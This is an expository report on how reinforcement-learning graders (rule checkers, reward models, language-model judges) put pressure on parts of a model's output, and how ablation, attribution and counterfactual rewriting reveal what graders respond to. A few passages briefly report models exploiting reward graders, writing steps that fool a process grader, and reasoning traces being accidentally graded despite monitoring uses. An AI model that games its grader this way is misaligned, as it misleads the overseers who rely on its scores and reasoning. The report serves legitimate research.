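# Which parts of a model's output are under optimization pressure from its grader

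## What a grader scores and how the score reaches the text

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several outputs, a grader gives each one a numerical score, and an update makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use it to improve the mathematics, code, research reports and conversation of models that can already write fluently. The grader may be a short program that compares an answer with a key, a neural network that imitates people's preferences, or a second language model that follows written instructions.

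A model's output usually has several separable parts, or components. Many models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and some call tools such as a search engine. The answer often comes with an explanation and a caveat about its limits. Few graders respond to all of these components, but people also rely on the ones that don't affect the score. For example, a user decides from the caveat how far to trust the answer, and a safety team reads the reasoning for signs of misconduct. Whether those components stay accurate and readable depends partly on the optimization pressure on them, meaning how strongly training pushes the probability of a component, or of some feature of it, up or down on average. The pressure can also be zero.

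### One output and three graders

Suppose someone asks a model for the height of the Eiffel Tower in metres. The table splits a possible output into parts and shows which parts each of three graders would read in one plausible setup. The graders are a checker that extracts the marked answer, a reward model that scores the final response, and a judge that receives the whole transcript.

| Component | Text | Rule-based checker | Reward model | Language-model judge |
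|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | I remember 324, but a new antenna may have changed that. | not read | not read | read |
| Search call | Eiffel Tower current height | not read | not read | read |
| Answer | 330 | read | read | read |
| Explanation | An antenna added in 2022 raised the tower from 324 metres. | not read | read | read |
| Caveat | The figure includes antennas, so it could change again. | not read | read | read |

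The checker is the simplest of the three. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) trains models on factual questions and scores correctness by matching the final answer against accepted strings and aliases, ignoring the reasoning block. For programming tasks, a set of tests determines the correctness score.

A reward model is a neural network that maps text to a number, and developers often train it on pairs of responses with a label for the better one. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs and applied it only to the final summary, with the aim of "minimizing interference with the underlying reasoning process". It trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and applied it to the reasoning as well as the summary. The developer therefore chooses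 how much of the output to score, whatever the type of grader.

A language-model judge works from a prompt containing the response and some instructions. The judge in *TruthRL* (2025) compares a prediction with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains a search agent with a judge that scores the finished report from 0 to 4 on each criterion in a list. The weighted mean of those scores makes up half of the reward. The other half rewards correct formatting (0.2), citation quality (0.2) and sufficient use of search (0.1). Under such a scheme, the search call in the table would earn credit through the search-use term, even though the rubric judge scores only the report.

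Judges have replaced reward models for some tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rules and test cases for tasks with easily checked answers. For other tasks, it replaces the conventional reward model with the model being trained, which acts as the judge and is guided by rubrics.

### Unseen, unweighted and penalised

An ungraded component, one that doesn't affect the score, is either unseen or unweighted. An unseen component never reaches the grader, like the search call under the rule-based checker. An unweighted component reaches the grader, but its content doesn't change the score. Reading the code that assembles the grader's input is enough to identify unseen components, but identifying unweighted ones requires measurement, since a neural grader's score may depend on text its instructions never mention, or not depend on text they do mention.

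A penalised component, unlike an unweighted one, lowers the score. The judge prompt in *TruthRL* shows how little may separate the two. It has a rule for matching numbers and a rule that a self-contradictory prediction must score 0, but none about caveats as such. A judge that follows it should therefore give "330 metres, including antennas" full marks, which makes the caveat unweighted. If the caveat instead reads "though it may be 324", the judge may find a contradiction and score the output 0. *Beyond Math and Code* applies the same penalty to refused, empty and incorrect answers, so a model that replaces its answer with an admission of ignorance scores no better than one that guesses wrong.

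These labels often fit one feature of a component better than the whole component. That same reward subtracts points for excess length, so a reasoning trace whose words the string matcher never checks can still lower the score by being too long. *DeepSeek-R1* added a reward for the share of the trace's words in the target language, after an earlier model had mixed English and Chinese. The language reward put direct pressure on the language of the reasoning but did not score its logic.

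### From one score to every token

A widely used algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of outputs to the same prompt (16 in *DeepSeek-R1*), and the grader scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage. The update then multiplies the adjustment for every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output by that output's advantage. According to *DRACO* (2026), a positive advantage makes the token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it unchanged.

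If the model answers 330 in one of four outputs to the Eiffel Tower question and 324 in the other three, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. Leaving out the division, the correct output has an advantage of +0.75 and the others have −0.25 each. Every token of the correct output gets +0.75, including those in the search call and the caveat. If all four outputs had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

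The mathematics behind this is the policy gradient, which Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write for language models as

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the output, *R* the score, *θ* the model's weights, *π* the probability the model assigns to the output, and *J* the average score that training tries to raise. The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, so the logarithm turns into a sum over tokens. With *G* sampled outputs and the advantage *A* in place of the raw score, the estimate becomes

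$$\hat g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\sum_t s_{i,t},$$

where *s* is the gradient of a single token's log-probability, that is, the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more likely after the text before it.

The advantage *A* is indexed by output, *i*, but not by token position, *t*. If the grader reads only the answer, *A* depends only on the answers, but the inner sum still runs over the whole output, so tokens outside the answer receive the same multiplier as those in it. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) state this as a theorem in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* and note that a decisive step and filler get identical credit. *Agon* (2026) points out that, with an answer-only checker, two outputs that reach the same answer have the same advantage regardless of their reasoning.

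Errors can receive positive credit when they appear in outputs with positive advantages. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to mark local mistakes in such outputs during the first 50 updates of a small model. At the checkpoints they analysed, between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens inside marked errors received positive credit. These counts show that the problem persists, but not what share of the text it affects.

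A developer doesn't have to apply the same multiplier to every token, and can exclude some tokens from the update. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), the reward depends only on whether an answer agrees with the majority of the group, but the method excludes the answer's tokens from the update. All the learning therefore comes through the reasoning, which shows that the text a grader scores and the text an update adjusts can be entirely separate.

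### Text before the answer and text after it

Ungraded text does not necessarily come under the same pressure as the answer. Pressure is an average over many samples, and a multiplier that is large in each sample can still average to zero.

Take a yes-or-no choice that the model makes with probability *p*, such as whether to add the caveat. When the model adds it, the update pushes the log-odds of adding it up by (1 − *p*) times the score. When the model leaves it out, the update pushes them down by *p* times the score. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives the expected push:

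$$p(1-p)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{included}]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{left out}]\big),$$

with both averages taken over continuations of the same preceding text. What counts is the difference the choice makes to the score.

That difference is zero for a caveat that follows the answer and that the grader doesn't see, because the answer is already written when the model adds the caveat or leaves it out. Suppose the model adds the caveat one time in five, and the output has an advantage of +0.75 either way. Training pushes the caveat up by 0.8 × 0.75 the one time in five it appears and down by 0.2 × 0.75 the other four, so the average push is exactly zero. Han and Hu use the same identity to explain why subtracting an average from the scores leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

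The search call comes before the answer, so the expected push on it can be nonzero. If the model searches half the time, and answers correctly in 60% of cases when it searches and 20% when it does not, the expected push towards searching is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, even though the checker never reads the search call. A language model conditions each token only on the tokens before it, so only text before the answer can change the answer and, through it, the score.

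*GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) weights each token by how sensitive the final answer is to it. Tokens after the answer got weights near zero. Pala, Toh and Poria reset these to an average weight because they were concerned that the model might otherwise become less certain about when to stop.

Text that comes before the answer can influence it, but doesn't always. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) found tasks on which cutting the reasoning short barely changed the model's answer. The cancellation after the answer is also imperfect in practice. Some implementations divide each output's contribution by its length, so a longer caveat shrinks the multiplier for the whole output. Batches are also finite, and the leftover noise moves the weights a little at every step. In an artificial decision task, Lou and colleagues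 found that giving each step its own credit worked better than the shared multiplier, and that the advantage grew with longer sequences and smaller groups.

### Outcome rewards, process rewards and two ties to the starting model

The checker in the Eiffel Tower example gives an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer or end state. A process reward depends on the intermediate steps and can credit parts of the same output differently. For example, *Beyond Math and Code* scores individual sentences and applies each score to the tokens in that sentence.

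Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, test a way to score steps without a grader that reads them. They cut each solution at five points, let the model finish it several times from each cut, and credit each segment with the change in the share of correct endings. With four continuations per cut, the continuations made up 91% of all tokens generated in training. When a grader does read the steps, the model can learn to write steps that look correct to the grader but are not, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. *DeepSeek-R1* reports using no neural reward model on reasoning tasks, for either outcomes or steps, because models had exploited such graders in large-scale training.

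Supervised fine-tuning usually comes before reinforcement learning. It needs no grader because developers train the model to raise the probability of each token in example outputs. Since the examples can include reasoning, tool calls and caveats, this stage can shape components that no later reward applies to. Zhu and colleagues used 200 queries for this stage, with reasoning, searches and reports written by GPT-5.1.

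During reinforcement learning, the KL penalty subtracts *β* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the objective. The divergence grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically the one produced by fine-tuning. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) says the penalty is meant to keep the model from drifting too far. It applies to every token whether or not a grader reads it, which is one reason to expect ungraded text to stay close to how it started. How strongly training holds the model to its starting point varies a good deal. Singh and colleagues used no penalty, while *DeepSeek-R1* set *β* to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the reference changed as training went on.

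### Three questions to keep apart

The training code shows which parts of the output the grader receives, but someone has to check it. OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading reasoning traces, yet it has reported accidentally grading some while training released models, including GPT-5.4 mini. To find out which components affect the score, one has to alter a component and score the output again. Finding out what training changes in the model requires comparing outputs from before and after, because all components come from the same weights, and an update that improves the answers can also alter the caveats.

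These questions had three different answers in one episode from Singh and colleagues' runs. Their default checker looked for a boxed answer, the usual format for mathematics problems, and if it found none it took the last number in the solution. The box was visible to the checker but did not affect the score as long as the answer was also the last number. If anything, boxing helped, because the checker would then ignore any stray number after the answer. Even so, the models gradually stopped boxing their answers. A stricter checker that credited only boxed answers ended the drift without reducing accuracy. If the default checker put no pressure on boxing, that would explain why nothing maintained the habit, but not why it steadily declined.

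## How ablation and attribution show what a reward model responds to

The checker in Singh and colleagues' runs was a short program, so reading it was enough to see why an unboxed answer could still earn full marks. A reward model often has billions of weights, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether it rewards an explanation or a caveat, so researchers have to experiment. Input ablation removes or alters part of the reward model's input and measures how the score or ranking changes. Attribution divides a single score among the tokens, sentences or attributes of the input.

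To find what a reward model responds to, researchers delete part of the input, rewrite it so that one attribute changes, divide the score among tokens, or train new reward models on shortened responses. All four methods can mislead, and a test that wrongly finds no effect would make a graded component look ungraded.

### Deleting parts of a solution

The most direct test is to delete a component and score what is left. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, applied it to four open reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. Two are Skywork-o1 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two are built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Both Skywork models and one Llama model are process reward models, and for these the researchers used the score at the last step. The other Llama model is an outcome reward model, which is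 trained to predict whether a solution reaches the right answer but still takes the whole solution as input.

Xu and colleagues removed either the question, the first half of the solution steps, the second half, or every step, which left only the box with the final answer. In other versions, they replaced the question with one from another problem or replaced its numbers with random ones. For each version they recorded the absolute error |*r* − *r*\*|, where *r* is the score for the full input and *r*\* the score for the altered one. They scored 32 sampled solutions per question with the smaller Skywork model, on four sets of problems: GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH500, GaoKao-2023-En (from China's university entrance exam) and OlympiadBench.

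Removing the question generally changed the score least, and removing every step consistently changed it most. Removing the second half of the steps often changed it more than removing the first half. Swapping the question had a moderate effect. Putting random numbers in the question had a larger effect, especially on GSM8K.

### A changed score and a changed ranking

A large change in a reward model's scores may not affect training. Suppose the model scores four outputs to the same prompt 4, 3, 3 and 2, then scores them 3, 2, 2 and 1 when the question is missing. Every score falls by 1, but the ranking stays the same, and so do the advantages in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. A much smaller change can matter when scores are close. If two outputs score 3.01 and 3.00, lowering the first score by 0.02 reverses their ranking.

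Much of the variation in a reward model's scores can be between prompts. This part cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared, so it doesn't indicate which response is better. *Poolwise* (2026) reports that it made up about half of the variation in one Skywork reward model's scores.

For this reason, Xu and colleagues also compared rankings. They had a language model write groups of 4 to 32 solutions to each problem in MATH500 and OlympiadBench, ranked the solutions with the smaller Skywork model, and ranked them again after each alteration. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Removing the question gave the highest correlation with the original ranking at every group size, while removing the first half of the steps gave a much lower one.

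Their third measure was best-of-*N* selection, in which a model writes *N* solutions and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The table gives the percentage of correct picks, averaged over GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math, at the largest *N* tested for each reward model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the solutions that the Skywork reward models scored, and a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote those that the Llama reward models scored.

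| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question removed | First half of steps removed | Second half of steps removed | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, *N* = 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, *N* = 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| Llama outcome model, *N* = 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 24.0 |
| Llama process model, *N* = 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 23.2 |

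Selecting solutions with the smaller Skywork model improved the result by only 2.1 points, to 66.5. Removing the question lowered it by 0.4 points, to 66.1. Removing the first half of the steps lowered it by 1.0, and removing the second half lowered it by 1.9, nearly the whole gain. The smallest of these differences are probably noise. On MATH500 alone, the same reward model picked slightly better solutions without the question than with it, at all three group sizes.

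The finding that the question hardly matters does not hold for the Llama outcome model. Selection with that model added 10.4 points, and removing the question reduced that gain by 3.0 points, the same as removing the first half of the steps.

The steps do affect the choice for all four reward models. Removing the second half of a solution usually removes the final answer too, so the resulting loss of accuracy could come from the missing answer. Removing the first half leaves the answer in place, but it still lowered accuracy for every reward model at every group size. That includes the reward model whose developers trained it to predict only whether the answer was right. So if a developer passes whole solutions to such a grader, training puts direct pressure on the reasoning as well as the answer.

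It is less clear which features of the reasoning raise the score. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess coherence and consistency with the question, rather than whether the reasoning is valid. Their results fit that conclusion, but none of the six alterations inserts a logical error into an otherwise intact solution, so the experiment can't distinguish a reward model that checks the logic from one that responds to a complete solution in a familiar form.

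### When two components carry the same information

Deleting one component at a time can miss components that matter. In the Eiffel Tower response, both the explanation and the caveat mention antennas. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for the correct answer and 1 point if the response mentions antennas anywhere.

| Response | Score | Change from full response |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, explanation and caveat | 3 | |
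| Explanation removed | 3 | 0 |
| Caveat removed | 3 | 0 |
| Both removed | 2 | −1 |

The reward model gives one point for something the explanation and the caveat have in common, and either one is enough to earn it. Removing just one of them therefore leaves the score unchanged, and someone who tested each this way would conclude that the reward model ignores both. Adding just one to the bare answer raises the score by a full point, so each seems to be worth a point, although together they add only one.

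Removing components in combination solves this, but the number of combinations doubles with each component, reaching 32 for the five in the earlier table. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes LIME, a method that samples many variants of the input with different tokens deleted or masked and fits a simple model to the results. If the simple model is a weighted sum, fitting it to the four scores above gives the explanation and the caveat half a point each.

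The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, gives the same split. It averages what each component adds over every possible order of adding the components. According to *ShapE-GRPO* (2026), this is a poor fit for text within a single response, because swapping tokens or sentences usually changes the meaning. Giving each component half a point is also only a convention for dividing the credit. It doesn't predict the effect of removing only the caveat, which still leaves the score unchanged.

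Redundancy may also explain why removing the question had so little effect on the Skywork models. A worked solution usually repeats the numbers and names in the question, so a reward model can reconstruct most of the problem from the solution. Replacing the question with a different one instead gives the reward model two conflicting problems. With the Llama reward models, this reduced the accuracy of the selected solutions to slightly below that of a single unselected solution. Those models' scores must depend on the question, since otherwise the swap would not have changed which solutions they selected.

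A similar caution applies to *Lost in the Context*, in which Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations from Anthropic, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They masked more and more of the conversation, starting from the beginning, and measured how often the model still scored the preferred response higher. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full conversation, 71.88% with half of it masked, and still 68.48% with 90% masked.

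Dou and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward model gives too little weight to context when judging responses. However, they also found that the text relevant to judging a response tends to come near the end of the conversation, where the user's latest request is. Masking from the beginning removes that part last. With 97% masked, accuracy fell to 61.84%, and since guessing would give 50%, the last few per cent of the conversation accounted for a large part of the model's accuracy above chance. The result shows that early turns mattered little to this reward model. It is weaker evidence about the latest request, and it doesn't show which components of the response mattered, because Dou and colleagues left the responses intact.

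### Inputs unlike the training data

A reward model is trained on complete, fluent responses. An ablated input may look like nothing in its training data, so the score can change because the input is strange, regardless of how much the removed text mattered. A lone answer box is an extreme case. The large errors that Xu and colleagues found after removing every step could mean that the steps are important, or that the reward model cannot sensibly score an answer box alone.

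Even invisible formatting can have this effect. *Poolwise* measures how much higher a reward model scores responses paired with their own prompts than with random ones. For one Skywork reward model, the margin was 3.16. Removing the marker that closes a message in the chat format cut the margin to 0.51, while removing the opening marker made no difference. A likely reason is that many reward models compute the score from the network's state at the final token, as Dou and colleagues describe for theirs, and were trained to do so only when that token is the closing marker. Truncation that removed the marker along with the last sentence could therefore make the score seem to depend very little on the prompt.

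Keeping the formatting intact solves part of the problem. Another precaution is to replace text instead of deleting it, which keeps the input closer to normal text. ReAgent, another method covered in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, swaps each token for plausible alternatives and measures the change in the output. The result then depends on the alternatives. For example, replacing "330" with "324" tests something different from replacing it with "the".

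### Rewriting a response twice

For attributes that run through a whole response, such as its tone or complexity, there is nothing to delete. Researchers instead ask a language model to rewrite the response so that only the attribute changes, and score both versions. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define the target as an average treatment effect:

$$\text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\big].$$

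Here *X* is the prompt, *R* is the reward model's score, and *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are versions of a response that differ only in whether they have the attribute. Comparing the average scores of existing responses with and without the attribute does not measure the attribute's effect on the score. For example, if longer responses in the data are also more helpful, the comparison mixes the effects of length and helpfulness.

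Rewriting is also flawed, because language models change things they were supposed to leave alone. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this by testing whether starting with a vowel affects a film review's score, which it should not. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make those reviews start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, which makes starting with a vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points, when the reward model was responding to the spelling.

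Their solution is to rewrite the review a second time. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that started with a vowel, and this third version also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives an effect of zero, as it should.

Let *b* be the score of a response without the attribute, *t* the value of the attribute and *e* the value of whatever else the rewriter changes. The original scores *b* + *t*. The first rewrite, which removes the attribute, scores *b* + *e*, and the second, which restores it, scores *b* + *t* + *e*. Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the original's gives *t* − *e*. Subtracting it from the second rewrite's score gives *t*, because both texts have been through the rewriter and *e* cancels. If the original response lacks the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it.

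Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives unbiased estimates under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to that of the attribute. Both assumptions could fail for the components in this report's example. Adding a caveat lengthens the response and removing one shortens it, so the effect of length depends on the direction of the rewrite and does not cancel. The estimate for the caveat would then include any effect of length on the score.

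For several leading reward models, simply comparing existing responses gave much larger effects for length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the well-known "length bias" of reward models may come from how people measured it. One reward model, from the company NCSOFT, was meant to be less biased towards long responses than an earlier model, but they estimate that it improved less than it had seemed to.

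The method also distinguishes between removing an attribute from responses that have it and adding it to responses that lack it. The two effects can differ substantially. In the worked example, adding the caveat to a bare answer raises the score by a point, while removing it from the full response leaves the score unchanged. Reber and colleagues caution that even a correct estimate does not show how a language model trained on the reward would behave.

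*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a reward model's preferences by rewriting responses. Given two responses, a language model names behaviours that might account for the higher score. A rewriter then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Explanations from smaller models that He and colleagues had trained on the outcomes of such tests passed 38% to 48% of the time.

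The rewriter may have caused some of the failures, but the figures are a reason to doubt plausible accounts of what a reward model rewards. The explanations were still useful for finding faults. He and colleagues listed six suspected biases in one reward model. One of these, a preference for precisely quantified uncertainty, concerns caveats. They then trained the reward model on examples in which a worse response showed one of these features. Its average score on a test of resistance to superficial cues rose from 70.2 to 78.7, compared with 76.2 after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

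Rewrites can also be used in training to change what a reward model responds to. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) add two kinds of pairs to the training data. The first pairs a response with a rewrite in which a language model has improved or worsened one attribute, such as factual accuracy. The second puts two responses under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, which teaches the reward model not to reward style when neither response answers the question. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, by up to 5.4%. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrites only approximate true counterfactuals.

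### Dividing the score among tokens

Attribution methods go down to single tokens. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the change in the score when a blank takes its place:

$$I_i=R(E)-R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing})\approx\nabla_{e_i}R(E)^{\top}(e_i-e_\varnothing).$$

*E* is the list of embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the network. *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is the embedding of token *i*, and *e*<sub>∅</sub> is the embedding of the blank. The exact calculation in the middle needs a separate run of the reward model for every token. The approximation on the right uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as an embedding moves slightly. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all tokens.

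This shortcut assumes that the score changes at a constant rate between the token and the blank. It also has the same problem with redundancy. In the Eiffel Tower example, a small change to the caveat leaves the score at 3 as long as the explanation earns the point, so the gradient for the caveat is zero too.

Wu and colleagues use the results to train language models. They give every token the ordinary reward from a process reward model and add a bonus that depends on the token's influence. They keep the ordinary reward because the influence scores can be "inherently noisy or imprecise". In one series of experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.0% accuracy with an outcome reward alone, 50.6% with the process reward added, and 53.8% with the token-level version.

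Attribution improved accuracy with one choice of blank but not with another, and neither is obviously the right one. The 53.8% came from using the padding token, which normally fills unused space. When Wu and colleagues instead used the token that marks the end of a text, accuracy was 50.3%, slightly below the result without token attribution.

A later version of the paper, *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026), also tests the direction of each token's influence. A variant that rewarded tokens for raising the score and penalised them for lowering it did worse than one that used only the size of the influence. If the directions were reliable, one would expect using them to help, so better training results don't establish that the attributions describe the reward model correctly.

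*Grad2Reward* (2026) applies the same idea to a language-model judge. It multiplies each token's embedding by the gradient of the probability of the judge's verdict, which amounts to using an all-zero blank.

Attention weights are a poor guide to which tokens affect a reward model's score, even though they record how much the network draws on each token. Dou and colleagues found that in their reward model, the marker at the start of the text received between a third and a half of the attention in every group of layers, although it has no content. The response received at most a fifth.

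*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of attribution with intervention. It used attribution to divide the scores of two reward models among 64 internal parts, two for each of 32 layers. It then replaced each part's activity with that part's activity on the other response in a preference pair, and measured how far the score moved. The two methods ranked the parts differently, with an average rank correlation of −0.256 for one reward model and −0.027 for the other. In one pair, attribution gave the most credit to a part of the last layer, but replacing that part had almost no effect, while replacing a part of the first layer moved the score by about 30 points.

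Nadaf's explanation is that other paths through the network make up for the loss of a late layer, which is the redundancy problem again. The comparison used only three preference pairs per reward model and did not test token attributions, so it does not show that they fail as badly. It is still a good reason to check them by ablation before drawing conclusions.

Researchers can also track a score as the response unfolds. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes reward models that give meaningful scores to unfinished responses, and tests one by asking for the capital of Italy. "Rome" on its own got the highest score. In "It is Rome", the score dipped during the first two words and rose sharply at the third. Adding that Rome is also known as the Eternal City lowered the score at first, but it partly recovered once the statement turned out to be true. Calling Rome the City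 of Love also lowered the score. For this reward model, text after a correct answer still affected the score, and even a true addition lowered it slightly.

### Training on shortened responses

Some researchers shorten the reward model's training data instead of its input. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) took sets of paired responses, kept only the beginning of each response, and trained a new 2-billion-parameter reward model on each shortened set. They tested all the models on RewardBench.

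A reward model trained on full responses from a widely used set of 80,000 pairs reached 75.85% accuracy. Training on only the first 40% of each response gave 76.35%, and training on the first quarter gave 69.92%. Qi and colleagues call this pattern "shallow preference signals" and argue that the differences between good and bad responses mostly appear early. They found much the same with responses written by people (70.08% for full responses and 69.89% for the first 40%), so the pattern is not limited to text written by language models.

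Although the totals are nearly equal, the shortened data produced a reward model with different strengths. In the experiment with 80,000 pairs, keeping only the first 40% lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 70.4% and raised it on reasoning from 70.4% to 81.0%.

More importantly, this experiment shows that the beginnings of responses contain enough information to learn which one people preferred, but it doesn't show which parts a reward model trained on full responses uses. If the beginning and the end both indicate which response is better, that model can learn to use either or both, while a model trained only on beginnings can't use the end. As with the explanation and the caveat in the worked example, either half may then be dispensable, and the full model may still respond to both.

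Finding out which text an existing reward model responds to requires keeping the model fixed and shortening what it scores. Qi and colleagues did something close to this with a language model trained directly on preferences. Such a model implies a score for any text, based on how much more probable the text is under it than under the reference model. Scores for just the beginnings of responses agreed well with people's preferences, and the agreement improved as more of each response was included. The later text therefore contributed too, although this implied score is a sum over tokens and may behave differently from a separate reward model's score. A caveat in the last sentence might raise or lower a response's score without improving average accuracy on a benchmark.

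## What language-model judges respond to

Training fixes the kind of input a reward model can score. With a language-model judge, a developer can edit the prompt to show or withhold a component of the output and to specify what the judge should assess. This makes ablation easier, because the prompt can explain why a deleted component is missing. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) gave a judge only an agent's final reply and told it that missing steps were "not evidence of a failure". However, a visible component may still affect the score even when the judge is told to assess something else.

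A judge can also give reasons for its verdict, but reading them is not a substitute for running an ablation. Agreement with human labels is another common and useful check, but it doesn't show which text produced the verdicts. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains a tool-using agent with a reward based partly on a judge, reports that the judge matched human labels on 81% to 89% of verdicts, depending on the criterion.

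Any judge ablation needs a control, because verdicts vary even when the content stays the same. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had judges compare pairs of answers in both orders. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, where one model had written all the answers, as in a GRPO group. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) submitted the same code changes to three judges a second time and got the same verdict 88% to 92% of the time. If deleting a component changes one verdict in ten, the difference may therefore be due to this variation rather than the deletion.

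### Judging an answer with and without its reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested whether seeing the reasoning trace changes a judge's view of an answer. They had models answer 500 questions from each of four datasets, two factual and two mathematical. Up to ten judges then assessed each answer twice, once on its own and once with the trace. Both prompts asked only whether the answer was correct, and the judge had to reply "certain" or "uncertain" without explanation.

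The table covers answers from Qwen3-8B, a small model, to Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct. Accuracy is the percentage of verdicts that matched the truth.

| Judge | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, with reasoning | Answers accepted, answer only | Answers accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2 | 33.2 | 57.8 | 88.0 |
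| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.0 | 41.4 | 66.4 | 79.0 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 79.4 | 52.8 | 32.2 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 | 74.0 | 44.0 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4 | 76.2 | 55.8 | 35.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8 | 84.0 | 43.0 | 18.8 |

The traces made the weaker judges accept many more wrong answers. For example, when asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video was, Qwen3-8B put the song on the wrong album in its trace, then reasoned coherently to the wrong name. Tu and colleagues suggest that weak judges miss this kind of error because the reasoning after it is consistent.

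DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more accurate with the traces, but accuracy is a generous measure here because a judge that rejected every answer would score 76.8%. Part of Claude's gain came from being stricter. With the traces, it accepted fewer wrong answers (8%, down from 29%) but also fewer correct ones (56%, down from 91%). The gap between those two rates matters more for training than accuracy does, and Claude's gap narrowed from 62 to 48 points. DeepSeek-V3.1's gap widened slightly, from 46 to 52 points.

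Showing a judge the reasoning therefore helps when it contains an error that the judge can recognise, and even then the benefit is unreliable. When the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the answers, the reasoning traces slightly lowered the accuracy of both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 as judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote them, every judge did far worse with the traces. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 51.6% and Claude's from 90.0% to 55.8%. GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek's wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it. Tu and colleagues think this happens because a capable model's reasoning looks plausible even when it leads to a wrong answer.

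With the reasoning traces, Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2% to 94.6% on the easy mathematics problems in GSM8K, but 94.0% of the answers were correct and it accepted 99.0% of them. On a set of harder problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its accuracy fell from 67.9% to 57.9%, and four of the other five judges also did worse with the traces. GRPO needs scores that differ within a group, so a judge that accepts nearly everything is of little use for it.

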